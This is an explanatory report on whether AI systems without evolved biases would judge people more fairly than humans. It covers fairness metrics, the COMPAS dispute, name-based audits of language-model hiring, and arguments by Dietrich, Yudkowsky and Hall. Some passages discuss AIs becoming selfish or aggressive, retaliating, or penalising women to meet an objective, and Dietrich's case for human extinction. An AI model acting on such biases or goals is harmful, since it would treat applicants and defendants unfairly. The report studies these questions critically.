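# Whether machines without evolved biases treat people more fairly than humans do

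## What counts as an evolved bias and what counts as fair

Courts, banks, hospitals and employers use software to help decide who gets bail, a loan, treatment or a job interview. Researchers have documented at length the prejudices about race and sex that people bring to these decisions. Some philosophers, including Eric Dietrich, argue that these prejudices come from evolution, so machines, which did not evolve, could treat people more fairly than humans do. Critics reply that machines pick up prejudice from the records they learn from and the goals their builders set, or that learning systems can form prejudices of their own. Another objection is that fairness requires moral feeling, which an absence of bias does not provide.

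The dispute involves psychology, computer science and ethics. Its central terms, "bias" and "fair", each have several meanings, and an argument that works for one meaning can fail for another.

### Three things called bias

A bias can be a systematic error of judgment, meaning one that leans the same way each time. For example, people misjudge how soon an approaching object will reach them. Such errors can be useful. *The Paranoid Optimist*, by Haselton and Nettle, starts from the fact that wrong guesses in two directions rarely do equal harm. Ducking too early wastes a moment, while ducking too late gets someone hurt. Where the harms stayed unequal over evolutionary history, natural selection should favour minds that lean towards the less harmful mistake, even if they make more mistakes in total. Not every reported bias has this origin. *Adaptive rationality*, by Haselton, Bryant and colleagues,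 sorts the evidence into error management effects of this kind, heuristics (mental shortcuts) and artifacts of the experiments themselves.

The word "bias" also covers a preference for some people over others. A mother who feeds her own child first has this kind of bias, though she has not misjudged anything. So does someone who shows in-group favouritism, which means treating members of one's own group better than outsiders only because they are members.

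Statisticians use "bias" to mean a skew in data. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, give the example of a face dataset built by downloading pictures of celebrities. Groups with few celebrities will have few faces in it, and a recognition system trained on it will probably do worse on them. This can happen even if every picture is accurate and nobody involved dislikes those groups.

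These kinds of bias can cause one another. Recruiters' preferences skew a company's hiring records, and a program that learns from those records then makes systematic errors about the people the recruiters turned away. One kind can also occur without another, which is why Fazelpour and Danks define algorithmic bias neutrally, as systematic deviation from some standard, and ask which standard the speaker has in mind. Their running example is a university that predicts which students will succeed. A model that accurately reproduces past results has no statistical bias, but it has a moral one if its predictions depend in illegitimate ways on a student's gender. A designer who corrects for that makes the model deviate from the historical data, and so deliberately gives it a statistical bias.

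### Evolved or learned

In this report, an evolved bias is a tendency to favour or disfavour some people that exists because it helped human ancestors survive or reproduce. Showing that a tendency is common, or useful today, is not enough to establish that cause. Biologists call a trait an adaptation when its apparent design, meaning a fit between the organism and problems its ancestors faced repeatedly, points to natural selection. *Evolutionary and differential psychology* gives a similar definition. Some psychologists think, for example, that people evolved a specific disposition to find a partner attractive when others do. According to a commentary on *The neural basis of human female mate copying*, this behaviour has some hallmarks of an adaptation, such as complexity and specificity, but others are unconfirmed, including efficiency and the capacity to solve an adaptive problem. The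 behaviour might instead be a by-product of the general human habit of learning from others. Prejudice might be a by-product too, if people evolved to learn from others and then picked up the dislike from their culture.

Favouring kin is the clearest candidate for an evolved bias, because there is a theory that predicts it. The biologist William Hamilton reasoned that a relative carries some of the same genes, so helping a relative can spread the genes behind the helping. *Does Facial Resemblance Enhance Cooperation?* states the rule: help pays, in evolutionary terms, when

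r > c/b

where r is the degree of kinship, c the cost to the helper and b the benefit to the recipient. Full siblings have an r of one half, so help pays when the benefit is more than twice the cost. For first cousins, with an r of one eighth, it must be more than eight times the cost.

People cannot observe genetic relatedness (r) directly, however, so they estimate it from cues such as facial resemblance, having seen their mother care for the baby, or having grown up in the same home. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families*, a study of households that mix full, half and step-siblings, found that living together mattered more to how siblings relate than genetic relatedness did. An evolved bias can therefore depend on experience and can be applied to the wrong people. Calling a bias evolved is a claim about why it exists, and it can still involve a good deal of learning.

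Favouring one's group is a harder case. Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann (2016), in *Parochial Altruism*, describe the hypothesis that generosity within the group and hostility between groups evolved together, an idea that goes back to Darwin. A rival explanation is that people cooperate with those they expect to cooperate back, and take shared membership as a cue that someone will. *The development of ingroup favoritism in repeated social dilemmas* points to a difference between the two. If favouritism is an inherited trait, it might well show from the first encounter, whereas an expectation should change with experience. The distinction is not perfectly clean, because the evolutionary theory allows that the trait may be cultural rather than genetic.

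Hruschka and Henrich (2013) report in *Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism* that human populations also differ reliably in how much people favour family, friends and community over strangers. This is evidence against an instinct of fixed strength, but not against an evolved disposition that responds to local conditions. Neither explanation specifies which people will count as outsiders.

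### How a machine gets its dispositions

A machine has no biological ancestors, so by definition it has no evolved bias. It gets its dispositions from training. In the usual procedure, which Fazelpour and Danks describe, someone applies a learning algorithm to a dataset of past cases to produce a model that makes predictions about new cases.

The designers first choose a target, the recorded outcome that the model will learn to predict. The university in the example cares about "student success", but no file records that directly, so it must use a stand-in such as first-year grades, second-year grades or later salary. If minority students face extra difficulties in their first year, a model that predicts first-year grades will rate them lower than one that predicts second-year grades. The designers then gather training data, the past cases with their outcomes, and set an objective, the quantity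 that the system has to maximise or minimise, such as the average error of its predictions. The algorithm repeatedly tests the model on the data, measures its error and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce it. The resulting predictions partly reflect the statistics of the training data, including any effects of past racism on the recorded outcomes.

Deleting race and sex from the data does not remove the information about them. A postcode can be a proxy for race, meaning that it carries information about race even after the race column is deleted. Free text can do the same. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites work on nine language models in which the prose of résumés still revealed demographic identity after identifying details had been removed.

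Language models, the systems behind chatbots, go through the same procedure with text. Their first training objective rewards them for giving a high probability to the word (strictly, the fragment of a word) that actually comes next in an enormous body of mostly human writing. In post-training, developers then push the model towards wanted behaviour, for instance by having people or other models rate its answers and making highly rated answers more likely. This can counteract the effects of the first stage. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, suspect that post-training is why newer models no longer favour white-sounding names as an older one did, but they compared finished models and did not vary the post-training itself.

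### Measures of fairness, and why they conflict

Equal treatment means that people who differ only in race, sex or another protected trait get the same decision. Equal outcomes means that groups receive a benefit or burden at the same rate, so a court that detains 30% of white defendants also detains 30% of Black defendants. Equal error rates means that the decision maker makes each type of error at the same rate for every group. A court predicting crime can flag a person who would not have reoffended (a false positive) or clear a person who goes on to reoffend (a false negative). Makers of risk tools often appeal to predictive parity, which means that flagged people go on to reoffend at the same rate in every group.

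Each of these seems like a standard that any fair decision maker would meet. But suppose 50 people in one group of 100 will reoffend and 20 in another group of 100 will. In each group, a tool flags 80% of the people who will reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags do reoffend.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged by the tool | 50 | 20 |
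| Flagged and reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged but harmless | 10 | 4 |
| Share of reoffenders caught | 80% | 80% |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 80% |
| Share of harmless people flagged | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

A harmless person in the first group is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged. This can happen even if the tool doesn't know anyone's group, so the tool may still give everyone equal treatment.

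Equalizing one measure of fairness can make another unequal. To keep the false positive rate at 5% in both groups and still catch 80% of reoffenders, the tool must flag 40 of the first group's 50 reoffenders and only two or three of its 50 harmless people. The designers may not have good enough information to do this, and if they did, flags would be right about 94% of the time in the first group and 80% in the second. They could instead let the second group's false positive rate rise to 20%, but the tool would then flag 16 of the 80 harmless people there, and half its flags in that group would be wrong. Equalizing outcomes also leads to errors. If the tool had to flag 35 people in each group, then even with perfect predictions it would miss 15 reoffenders in the first and flag 15 harmless people in the second.

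The general relation comes from the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova. Write p for the share of a group that will reoffend (its base rate), PPV for the share of flags that are right, FNR for the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses and FPR for the share of harmless people whom it flags. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

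The formula follows from counting correct and wrong flags. The tool correctly flags a share p × (1 − FNR) of a group, and for each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the share of the group that is wrongly flagged, and dividing that by the harmless share, 1 − p, gives the FPR. In the example, the FPR is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for the first group and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% for the second. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different values of p, their FPRs must differ.

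Chouldechova was responding to a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that a high-risk score was about equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct for the data, which came from Broward County, Florida. In that data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. The earlier version of the paper (Chouldechova 2016) gives false positive rates of 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, and false negative rates of 28% and 48%. Applying the formula to these figures implies that a high-risk label was right about 62% of the time for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants.

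Base rates may also be inaccurate. Courts generally record new arrests, which only approximate new crimes. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, the recorded gap between the groups overstates the real one.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They required that a score of 30% mean a 30% chance of reoffending in each group, that people who reoffend have the same average score in each group, and that people who do not reoffend also have the same average score in each group. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, and they can hold approximately only if one of those cases approximately holds. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, so it covers human judges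 as well as software.

Suppose a human judge rules on the same 200 people, catches the same 80% of reoffenders in each group, and wrongly flags 20% of the harmless people in each. The judge meets the standard of equal error rates and the tool does not. The tool does better on predictive parity, because the judge's flags are right 80% of the time in the first group but only 50% in the second. The judge also flags 26 harmless people where the tool flags 14, without catching any more reoffenders. The judge's error rates are equal only because the judge treats the second group worse than the tool does. Whether the tool is fairer than the judge can't be answered until someone names a measure.

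The maxim that like cases deserve like treatment does not determine which measure of fairness to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* points out that the maxim could require either that people who are equally likely to reoffend get the same score, or that people with the same score be equally likely to reoffend. Some writers doubt that any formula captures fairness. Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, wants to replace "formal" with "substantive" algorithmic fairness, and Chouldechova too calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. Even if they are right, the arithmetic still rules out some combinations of fairness measures, though it does not determine which of those combinations matter.

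### The paired audit

Equal treatment is the easiest of these measures to test by experiment. In a paired audit, researchers submit two cases identical except for one trait, such as the race suggested by a name, and compare the decisions. Social scientists have used audit studies since the 1950s, according to *Auditing of AI* (2024), often to detect discrimination that people would not admit to in an interview. To study hiring, researchers send employers fictitious applications. Kline, Rose and Walters (2021) sent more than 83,000 for *Systemic Discrimination among Large U.S. Employers*.

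Gao and colleagues applied the design to language models. They took about 6,000 real job advertisements and wrote four pairs of candidates for each. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager, showed it one candidate at a time and asked for a one-word answer, yes or no, on whether to invite the person to a phone screen. The callback gap is the difference in percentage points between the two groups' yes rates, so only pairs with a split decision affect it. With GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, only the white-named candidate got a yes in 953 pairs, and only the Black-named candidate did in 443. The difference of 510, out of 24,024 pairs, is a gap of 2.12 points.

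Because only the name varies within a pair, it must have caused the gap. *What's in a Name?* (2024) points out that an audit of this kind identifies the effect of names rather than of race itself, and so does not strictly test for "disparate treatment", the American legal term for intentionally treating people differently because of race or sex. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) note in *Before a Human Reads the Name* that names also hint at education, income and citizenship.

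A test for racial bias can give different results depending on how it signals race. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three language models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They signalled the user's race by name, dialect, earlier conversation or explicit statement, and measured how each signal shifted the answers. The shifts for Black and white users correlated at about 0.98 when race was signalled in the same way, while the shifts for users of the same race correlated at only about 0.66 when it was signalled in different ways. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some signals suggested an advantage for Black users and others a disadvantage. An audit that uses only names measures one of these effects, and a null result from it is weak evidence about the others. Results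 also depend on the task. Keita and colleagues had the same models estimate salaries, recommend jobs and write assessments for matched résumés, and the size of the gender effect differed across the three tasks.

An audit that uses fictitious job applicants cannot measure error rates, because the applicants never go on to do the job well or badly. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, instead studied real defendants in New York City and an algorithm that had not trained on race. The algorithm recommended release for white defendants at a rate 8 percentage points higher than for Black defendants who were equally likely to miss court or face a new arrest. A paired audit that changed only the race in each defendant's file would have missed this gap, because the recommendations would have stayed the same.

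Their measurement was difficult because nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. Cases reach bail judges more or less at random, and some judges release far more people than others, so the economists used the trend across judges to estimate what would happen under one who released everybody. The 8 points therefore depend on an extrapolation, though a fairly natural one.

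Paired audits also hold fixed characteristics that earlier discrimination may have changed. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school diploma for internal transfers. The rule applied to everyone, but it shut out Black workers who could do the jobs without a diploma, which they lacked partly because of discrimination in schooling. An audit comparing Black and white workers with the same diploma would have missed this effect. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2022) reports an experiment designed to detect such effects. Real hiring managers received three sets of résumés. The first had white names, and the second had Black names with equally good work experience, as in an ordinary audit. The third had Black names and the thinner experience that Black applicants would have after facing the discrimination measured in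 an earlier field study.

The managers rated the first two sets almost the same, so a standard audit would have cleared the managers. They rated the third set about a fifth of a standard deviation below the first, even though the researchers had told them how the difference in experience came about. Some decisions also leave nothing to audit. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) points to jobs filled through acquaintances without an advertisement, and to the harm that builds up over a lifetime of small slights, neither of which an experiment with a single application would detect.

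## The argument that machines without an evolutionary past would be fairer

Eric Dietrich, a philosopher at Binghamton University, has argued since 2001 that intelligent machines could be morally better than people because they did not evolve. He made the case first in a journal of AI research, then in the magazine *Philosophy Now* in 2007, and again in 2011 in *Machine Ethics*, a collection that Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson edited. Dietrich, in *Homo sapiens 2.0*, the 2011 chapter, reasons in roughly these steps:

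1. Ordinary human wrongdoing, including racism and sexism, comes from evolved preferences for kin, for one's own group and for mating.
2. Education cannot remove these preferences.
3. Machines would not have them, because machines have no evolutionary past.
4. A machine as intelligent as a human would be conscious.
5. Engineers could give a conscious machine sympathy for others.
6. Such a machine would at once extend its sympathy to everyone.
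7. Machines would therefore be morally better than people, and so fairer.

### Evolved preferences and education

Dietrich limits his claim to wrongs that are statistically common, such as lying, stealing, assault, and discrimination by sex, race or religion. He leaves out people like Hitler and Pol Pot, whose extraordinary evil he thinks science cannot yet explain. He thinks the preference for kin explains why having a stepfather is the best predictor that a child will suffer abuse. He compares this with langur monkeys, where a new dominant male kills the infants his predecessor fathered. He attributes rape to the preference for mating and considers it either an adaptation or a by-product of adaptations.

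Racism comes from the preference for one's own group, which Dietrich attributes to group selection, in which a trait spreads because groups whose members have it do better than other groups. Group selection encourages cooperation within a group and, where groups compete openly, tends to produce hostility between them. On this account, people have a genetic tendency to dislike some group or other, and historical accident determines which groups they dislike.

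The preference for one's own group is the part of the argument that matters most for courts and employers. Dietrich lists sexism among common wrongs, but none of his examples in 2007 or 2011 explains why an employer would turn down a woman for a job she could do. In the 2007 manuscript, he refers readers to the 2001 article on sexism.

He also treats adaptations and by-products alike, since either way the behaviour is part of human nature. But the difference matters for machines, because prejudice may be a by-product of the human habit of learning from others, and many machines learn from people too.

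The premise about education has little support. Dietrich says it is fairly obvious that education and a good upbringing don't work. The 2007 version, *After The Humans Are Gone*, adds that teaching people to be better would either fail or require draconian measures. Yet he also describes moral progress at some length, including nations that once embraced slavery and came to see it as wrong. He thinks progress has a limit but doesn't say how anyone could tell where it is.

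In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall argues that better ideas have made human societies more peaceful. Forty thousand years ago, people lived in tribes of a few hundred that were more or less constantly at war. Their descendants have essentially the same genes but live in largely peaceful societies that span continents. If he is right, learning has already done a great deal to restrain hostility between groups, even if the underlying tendency remains.

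The argument that machines could be fairer than people today needs only the premise that education has not yet removed prejudice. Dietrich also concludes that people could not become as fair as machines, which requires the stronger premise that education will never remove it.

### The Copernican turn

In 1543 Copernicus argued that the Earth moves round the sun and is not the centre of the universe. Dietrich uses the phrase "Copernican turn" for the moral equivalent, realising that other people matter just as we do. He describes it as part of growing up, when a child learns that other people are real beings, with fears, hopes and pains like the child's own. The harder step is to generalise by reasoning that others are like me and I matter, so they matter too. Dietrich thinks this also supplies a motive, because one comes to care about other people's flourishing.

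The further people take the turn, the more moral they are. Dietrich thinks humans have failed to complete it in 200,000 years. Whole societies considered slavery decent 150 years ago, and some people still practise it although every country has outlawed it. He says a moral machine would find it trivial to extend its concern to everyone, and would know that slavery is wrong as soon as it considered the idea.

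A machine that cared equally about everyone would not favour an in-group, since group membership would have no bearing on whether someone matters. Equal concern would not settle every question of fairness, however. A machine that cares equally about all the defendants in a court may still have to choose between equal error rates and predictive parity, and its concern for them doesn't determine which to give up.

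### Fairness without extinction

Dietrich concludes that humans should let themselves die out once they have built these machines. Dietrich also gives an ecological reason, citing the biologist E. O. Wilson's estimate that half of all species could be extinct in a century if humans keep destroying the biosphere at the current rate.

Dietrich's conclusion that humans should go extinct requires further premises. One is that the things he values about humanity, such as art and science, would continue among machines. Another is that human lives are not worth continuing once better beings exist. A third is that it would be better for machines to live alone than alongside people. None of these premises concerns how a machine would treat a job applicant, so someone can reject all three and still think the machine would be fairer than a recruiter.

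The Copernican turn counts against extinction, because if everyone's hopes matter, so do those of people who want humanity to go on. Hall (2000), in *Ethics for Machines*, agrees with Dietrich that people have a duty to build machines morally superior to themselves if they can, but expects humans to survive and become better for having done it.

The claim about fairness is also easier to defend than the claim that machines would be morally better in general, because some evolved preferences may be worth having. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* raises the possibility that many people's belief in special duties to their families comes partly from an evolved tendency to favour kin. Few people would admire a father who cared no more for his own children than for strangers. But judges and recruiters must already be impartial at work, so the absence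 of such preferences in those jobs looks like a clear gain.

### Lacking one cause of prejudice

Even if evolution causes prejudice in people, machines that did not evolve could still be prejudiced, because prejudice can have other causes. Dietrich himself says that history determines which groups people dislike. A machine could learn those dislikes from the records people leave, without inheriting any hostility.

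The claim that machines would be *fairer* is comparative, and a rough formula shows what it requires. Suppose human prejudice has an evolved part, E, and a learned part, L, and that machine prejudice, M, is entirely learned. Prejudices probably don't add up this neatly, but on that assumption the machine is less prejudiced than people when

M < E + L

A machine without an evolutionary past has no evolved biases of its own, but its total bias could still be large. If it learned only the biases that people learn, it would be less biased than people by the amount that evolution contributes to human bias. But a machine that learns from human decisions can learn evolved biases too. A recruiter's choices reflect inherited and acquired preferences together, so a machine trained on them could be as biased as the recruiter even though it inherited nothing. If evolution contributes little to human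 bias, the machine's advantage is small at best.

Dietrich grants that evolution also made humans moral to some extent. A machine without an evolutionary past would lack that inherited morality too, so someone would have to supply a substitute.

In 2007 Dietrich suggested two ways to do this. One was to build in the best moral theories, which he thinks consist of universal truths that apply fairly to all beings. But a rule can be universal in form and still discriminate, so someone still has to choose the content of the rules. Hall, discussing Kant's test that one should act only on rules one could will as universal laws, asks whether it would allow a law requiring everybody to put redheaded white males first.

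Dietrich also suggested working out the algorithms of the human mind and copying them without at least some of the parts responsible for bad behaviour. A machine made this way would have an indirect evolutionary past. Its fairness would depend on how well the engineers found and removed the right parts. That may be difficult if, as Dietrich thinks, group selection produced both altruism within groups and hostility between them. Removing the hostility could damage the altruism if one mechanism is responsible for both. Dietrich says that even a society of better machines would probably have some bad or defective ones.

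### Consciousness and sympathy

By 2011 Dietrich's argument relied on machines having sympathy. He says sympathy is a felt emotion, so a sympathetic machine must be conscious. He admits that nobody knows what mechanism produces consciousness, but thinks engineers will get it "for free". He reasons that people are conscious machines made of meat with human-level intelligence, so any machine built with human-level intelligence will almost certainly be conscious too. He thinks even a robot cockroach would probably be conscious.

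People are only one kind of intelligent machine, so the fact that they are conscious does not show that an intelligent computer would be. People also digest food, and no one expects an intelligent computer to do that. The inference is more plausible if engineers closely copy the workings of the human mind, but no one knows which of those workings produce consciousness, so no one knows how close the copy must be. There is even less reason for confidence if a machine reaches the same level of intelligence by another route.

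Dietrich recognises that consciousness would not be enough for sympathy. He says the Copernican turn supplies the rest, because seeing that others matter produces the conscious experience of sympathy. Earlier in the chapter, however, he calls sympathy a part of the turn. If it is a part, engineers have to install it before the machine can make the turn, and he hasn't explained how. If it is a result, the machine must make the turn without it, presumably by reasoning. Dietrich attributes to Kant the view that reasoning can produce the turn, and rejects it because there are many intelligent evil people.

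Those people are also conscious, so they show that a mind can be intelligent and conscious and still not care about others. Dietrich could reply that evolved selfishness stops them from caring and that nothing would stop a machine. That would explain why a machine with sympathy might extend it more widely than people do, but not how the machine would get sympathy.

How much this damages the argument depends on whether a fair decision maker needs to feel anything. Some defenders of machine ethics believe a program can treat applicants fairly without sympathy. If they are right, the argument about fairness does not need the premises about consciousness.

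### Selfishness and self-flattery

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about how to build AI that is safe for humanity, made a narrower claim about evolution and bias in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, published in 2001, the same year as Dietrich's first article. He was concerned with selfishness and flattering beliefs about oneself rather than with race or sex. He argued that natural selection produced minds with self-centred goals because it acts mainly on individuals. Such goals depend on complicated machinery, which he said would not arise in a computer program by accident. An AI designed to help people therefore wouldn't have to suppress a selfish side, and a young AI asked about its own welfare might not understand what the question referred to.

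He explains self-flattery with an imaginary tribe of twenty thousand years ago, in which four equally competent people want to be chief:

- One admits to wanting the perks.
- One wants to serve the tribe and expects to do as well as anyone else.
- One wants to serve the tribe and honestly, but wrongly, expects to do far better than the others.
- One wants the perks and lies about being the best candidate.

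People who sincerely overrate themselves win the most support, because they can make grand promises without lying, which leaves others no lie to detect. Selection therefore favours such people. Yudkowsky saw no such pressure on an AI, whose beliefs would be as likely to favour a randomly chosen tadpole as the AI itself. He qualified this slightly, since a malfunction is more likely to fix on some part of the AI's own workings than on a tadpole. He thought that recreating the human bias would require evolving AIs in a society where they could cooperate, compete and lie, and where hard-to-fake outward signs revealed their real beliefs.

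Yudkowsky agrees with Dietrich that evolution produced an important moral failing and that a machine could lack it. His argument does not require machines to be conscious or education to fail. It also raises a problem for the Copernican turn, in which Dietrich's child starts from "I matter" and extends the thought to others. An AI that sees nothing special about its own welfare has no such starting point, so its builders would have to give it concern for others directly, as Yudkowsky proposed.

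A lack of selfishness has only limited bearing on prejudice. A manager may reject a talented applicant to protect his own position, and an unselfish machine would not. But a racist judge may have nothing to gain from the verdict. Yudkowsky also distinguishes wanting to do something for its own sake from doing it because it serves another goal. An AI with no urge for revenge might still hit back if it calculated that this would prevent further attacks. Similarly, a hiring program with no dislike of women could reject more of them if that helped it meet its objective.

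Yudkowsky's point about complicated machinery applies best to programs that people write by hand. A system that learns from text can acquire behaviour that nobody programmed. He allowed for something like this in a footnote, where he wrote that a fairly stupid AI might retrieve the answer "punch back" from its memories of human literature.

### Machines that need a conscience

Hall also expects machines to benefit from having no animal heritage. They could do without sexual jealousy and the instinct for rank that he blames for people's willingness to commit atrocities on orders. He says children are born ready for the nastiest surroundings they might encounter and grow out of it if they are lucky, whereas AIs could start out nice and learn selfishness only if they had to.

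Unlike Dietrich, Hall emphasized what evolution gave people that machines would lack. Hall argued in 2000 that human brains evolved to learn moral codes, much as they evolved to learn grammar. The codes spread because societies prospered when their members followed rules that went against self-interest. A machine starts with neither the codes nor the ability to learn them. Hall called building "superhuman sociopaths" blatantly stupid and wanted engineers to study the human moral sense closely enough to build something like it.

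In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, Hall attributes to Yudkowsky and others the suggestion that AIs would not need moral restraints because they would lack humanity's baser instincts. He replies that programmers could build in such instincts, and he expects AIs built for corporations to be aggressive and selfish. He also thinks selection will act on machines whether or not anyone wants it to, since people will make more copies of the programs they find useful. This weakens the premise that machines have no evolutionary past, because they may acquire one. Selection by customers differs from the selection that shaped humans, but it would reward fairness only if customers wanted fairness. An employer who prefers applicants of his own race might be happier with a program that favors them.

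So Hall agrees that machines could escape some evolved vices but denies that humans are stuck with theirs, and replaces sympathy with a conscience that engineers must supply. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Bill Hibbard (2005) drew a political conclusion from a similar starting point. He argued that people have to accept the competitive motives they evolved with but can design the motives of machines. He wanted a broad political movement to regulate those motives so that they preserve the trend towards social equality. On this view, designers can choose a machine's motives because it has no evolutionary past, and their choice determines whether it is fair.

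### Learning from ethicists

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, helped found machine ethics, the study of how to make machines behave ethically. *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) discusses the couple's earlier claim that machines have an advantage in moral judgment because they are impartial, while people often make decisions when they are emotional. In it, Susan Anderson says that humans "are not ideal beings" and that engineers can do better than copy them. The Andersons share Dietrich's low opinion of human impartiality, but they don't base their argument on evolution. Susan Anderson also hopes that work on ethical machines will inspire people to behave better.

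*How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, by Anderson and Anderson, describes a program that learned when a doctor should question a patient's refusal of treatment. Three duties can conflict in such a case: respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good. The Andersons wanted an objective principle for weighing these duties because, they say, people tend to emphasise whichever duty lets them rationalise their self-interest. Their machines don't need feelings, because the Andersons are concerned with what a machine does rather than what it is.

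They scored each possible action from −2, for a serious violation of a duty, to +2, for strongly fulfilling it. Suppose a patient refuses an antibiotic for religious reasons, understands the consequences, and risks complications that would not be severe. Accepting the refusal scores +2 for autonomy, −1 for avoiding harm and −1 for doing good. Trying to change the patient's mind scores −1, +1 and +1. Medical ethicists would accept the refusal.

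The researchers gave the program the ethicists' answers to four of the 18 possible types of case, and it learned a principle that gave the right answer for the other 14. Under this principle, a doctor should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would involve either any violation of the duty to avoid harm or a severe violation of the duty to do good.

This program is impartial about race and sex in the sense that its inputs contain neither. But someone has to supply the scores, and a doctor who takes women's decisions less seriously might rate a woman's refusal as less than fully autonomous. The program would then apply a fair principle to an unfair score. Its impartiality also came from its design, which gave it three hand-picked duties and a small set of cases on which experts agree. Michael Anderson is less confident about deep learning, the method behind modern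 language models. He doubts that anyone will be able to guarantee ethical behaviour from systems that learn from unvetted data.

### Ideal observers and moral advisers

The impartial judge is an old idea in ethics, and the philosopher Roderick Firth developed it in detail in the early 1950s. Firth held that whether an act is right depends on how an ideal observer would react to it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts and can vividly imagine all of them at once, including what other people experience. The observer is also disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. A machine without evolved preferences might easily count as disinterested and dispassionate, but it might do badly at imagining human experience or at reacting as a normal person would.

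In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) use a simpler ideal observer, who is informed, rational and impartial. They describe a transplant surgeon who was woken by a call at three in the morning about a donated kidney and had a few minutes to choose a recipient. The surgeon had no time to read the patients' charts and presumably liked some patients more than others. The two propose using surveys and experiments to find out which features of patients people consider morally relevant, then training an AI to predict what people would decide if they were not ignorant, confused or biased. They count favouritism towards family and friends, and racial and gender prejudice, as errors by people's own standards, since people criticise such bias in others.

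They don't say that evolution produced these errors, and they claim only that a properly programmed AI "could potentially reduce bias", because its designers can decide which features it takes into account. The difficulty is working out from people's survey answers what they would say without bias. The answers may contain prejudices that the respondents do not notice, and the researchers must decide which answers to correct.

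In 2018, Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an "artificial moral advisor" modelled on Firth's observer. The advisor would be disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but it would need only the facts relevant to the decision, and it would work from the user's own principles and values. It would not need to feel sympathy. Giubilini and Savulescu share Dietrich's view that human moral psychology has serious limits and that a machine could avoid some of them. They want the advisor to help people make better decisions rather than replace them.

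Such an adviser could help an employer who believes in equal treatment but judges identical applications differently when the names change. It could point out the inconsistency, which the employer may not have noticed. An employer who believes that women should not hold senior posts is a harder case, because an adviser that works from his principles could help him discriminate more consistently.

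## The argument that data, targets and design carry prejudice into machines

A machine that did not evolve can still be racist or sexist, because people supply the data it learns from and set its goals. Critics can therefore accept everything Dietrich says about human evolution and still reject his conclusion. Some machines copy prejudice from records or writing that people produced. Others leave one group worse off even though nobody involved is prejudiced, because their designers chose to predict a misleading outcome or to minimise a cost that happens to differ between groups.

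### Records of past decisions

The best-known case is a hiring tool that Amazon built in the 2010s and then abandoned. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, based his account on five people who knew the project. Starting in 2014, a team that grew to about a dozen people built 500 models, each for a particular kind of job and location. The models learned to recognise some 50,000 terms from résumés sent to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men. The tool rated new applicants from one to five stars.

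By 2015 Amazon had realised that its résumé-screening tool favoured men for software and other technical jobs. The tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It gave little weight to skills that most applicants shared, such as writing code, but scored applicants higher for using verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which male engineers used more often. Amazon made the models neutral to the terms it had found, but they could still have discriminated against women in other ways.

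Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the tool recommended unqualified people and its results were close to random. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. The case is therefore weak evidence that any woman lost a job because of the tool, though it is good evidence of how a model can come to prefer men.

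A shortage of women among the applicants would not by itself produce this result. Suppose 900 men and 100 women apply, and recruiters hire 10% of each. A model trained to predict who gets hired would not learn to penalize the word "women's", because résumés containing it succeed as often as any others. It would learn a penalty if recruiters had hired only 5% of the women. Even with equal hiring rates, it would also learn one if the engineers had trained it to favor résumés resembling those of past employees, because 90% of those employees are men. Dastin does not specify what Amazon's models rewarded, so the recruiters, the engineers or both may have been at fault.

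In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) deliberately damaged the training data in seven datasets on matters such as income, credit and skin disease. They either removed some or all members of the disadvantaged group, or kept them and changed good outcomes to bad ones, for example by recording a good credit risk as a bad one. They then tested the resulting models on undamaged data. Removing people did less harm than researchers usually assume, while false outcomes could do far more, especially when other features revealed who belonged to the group.

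### Why deleting race or sex is not enough

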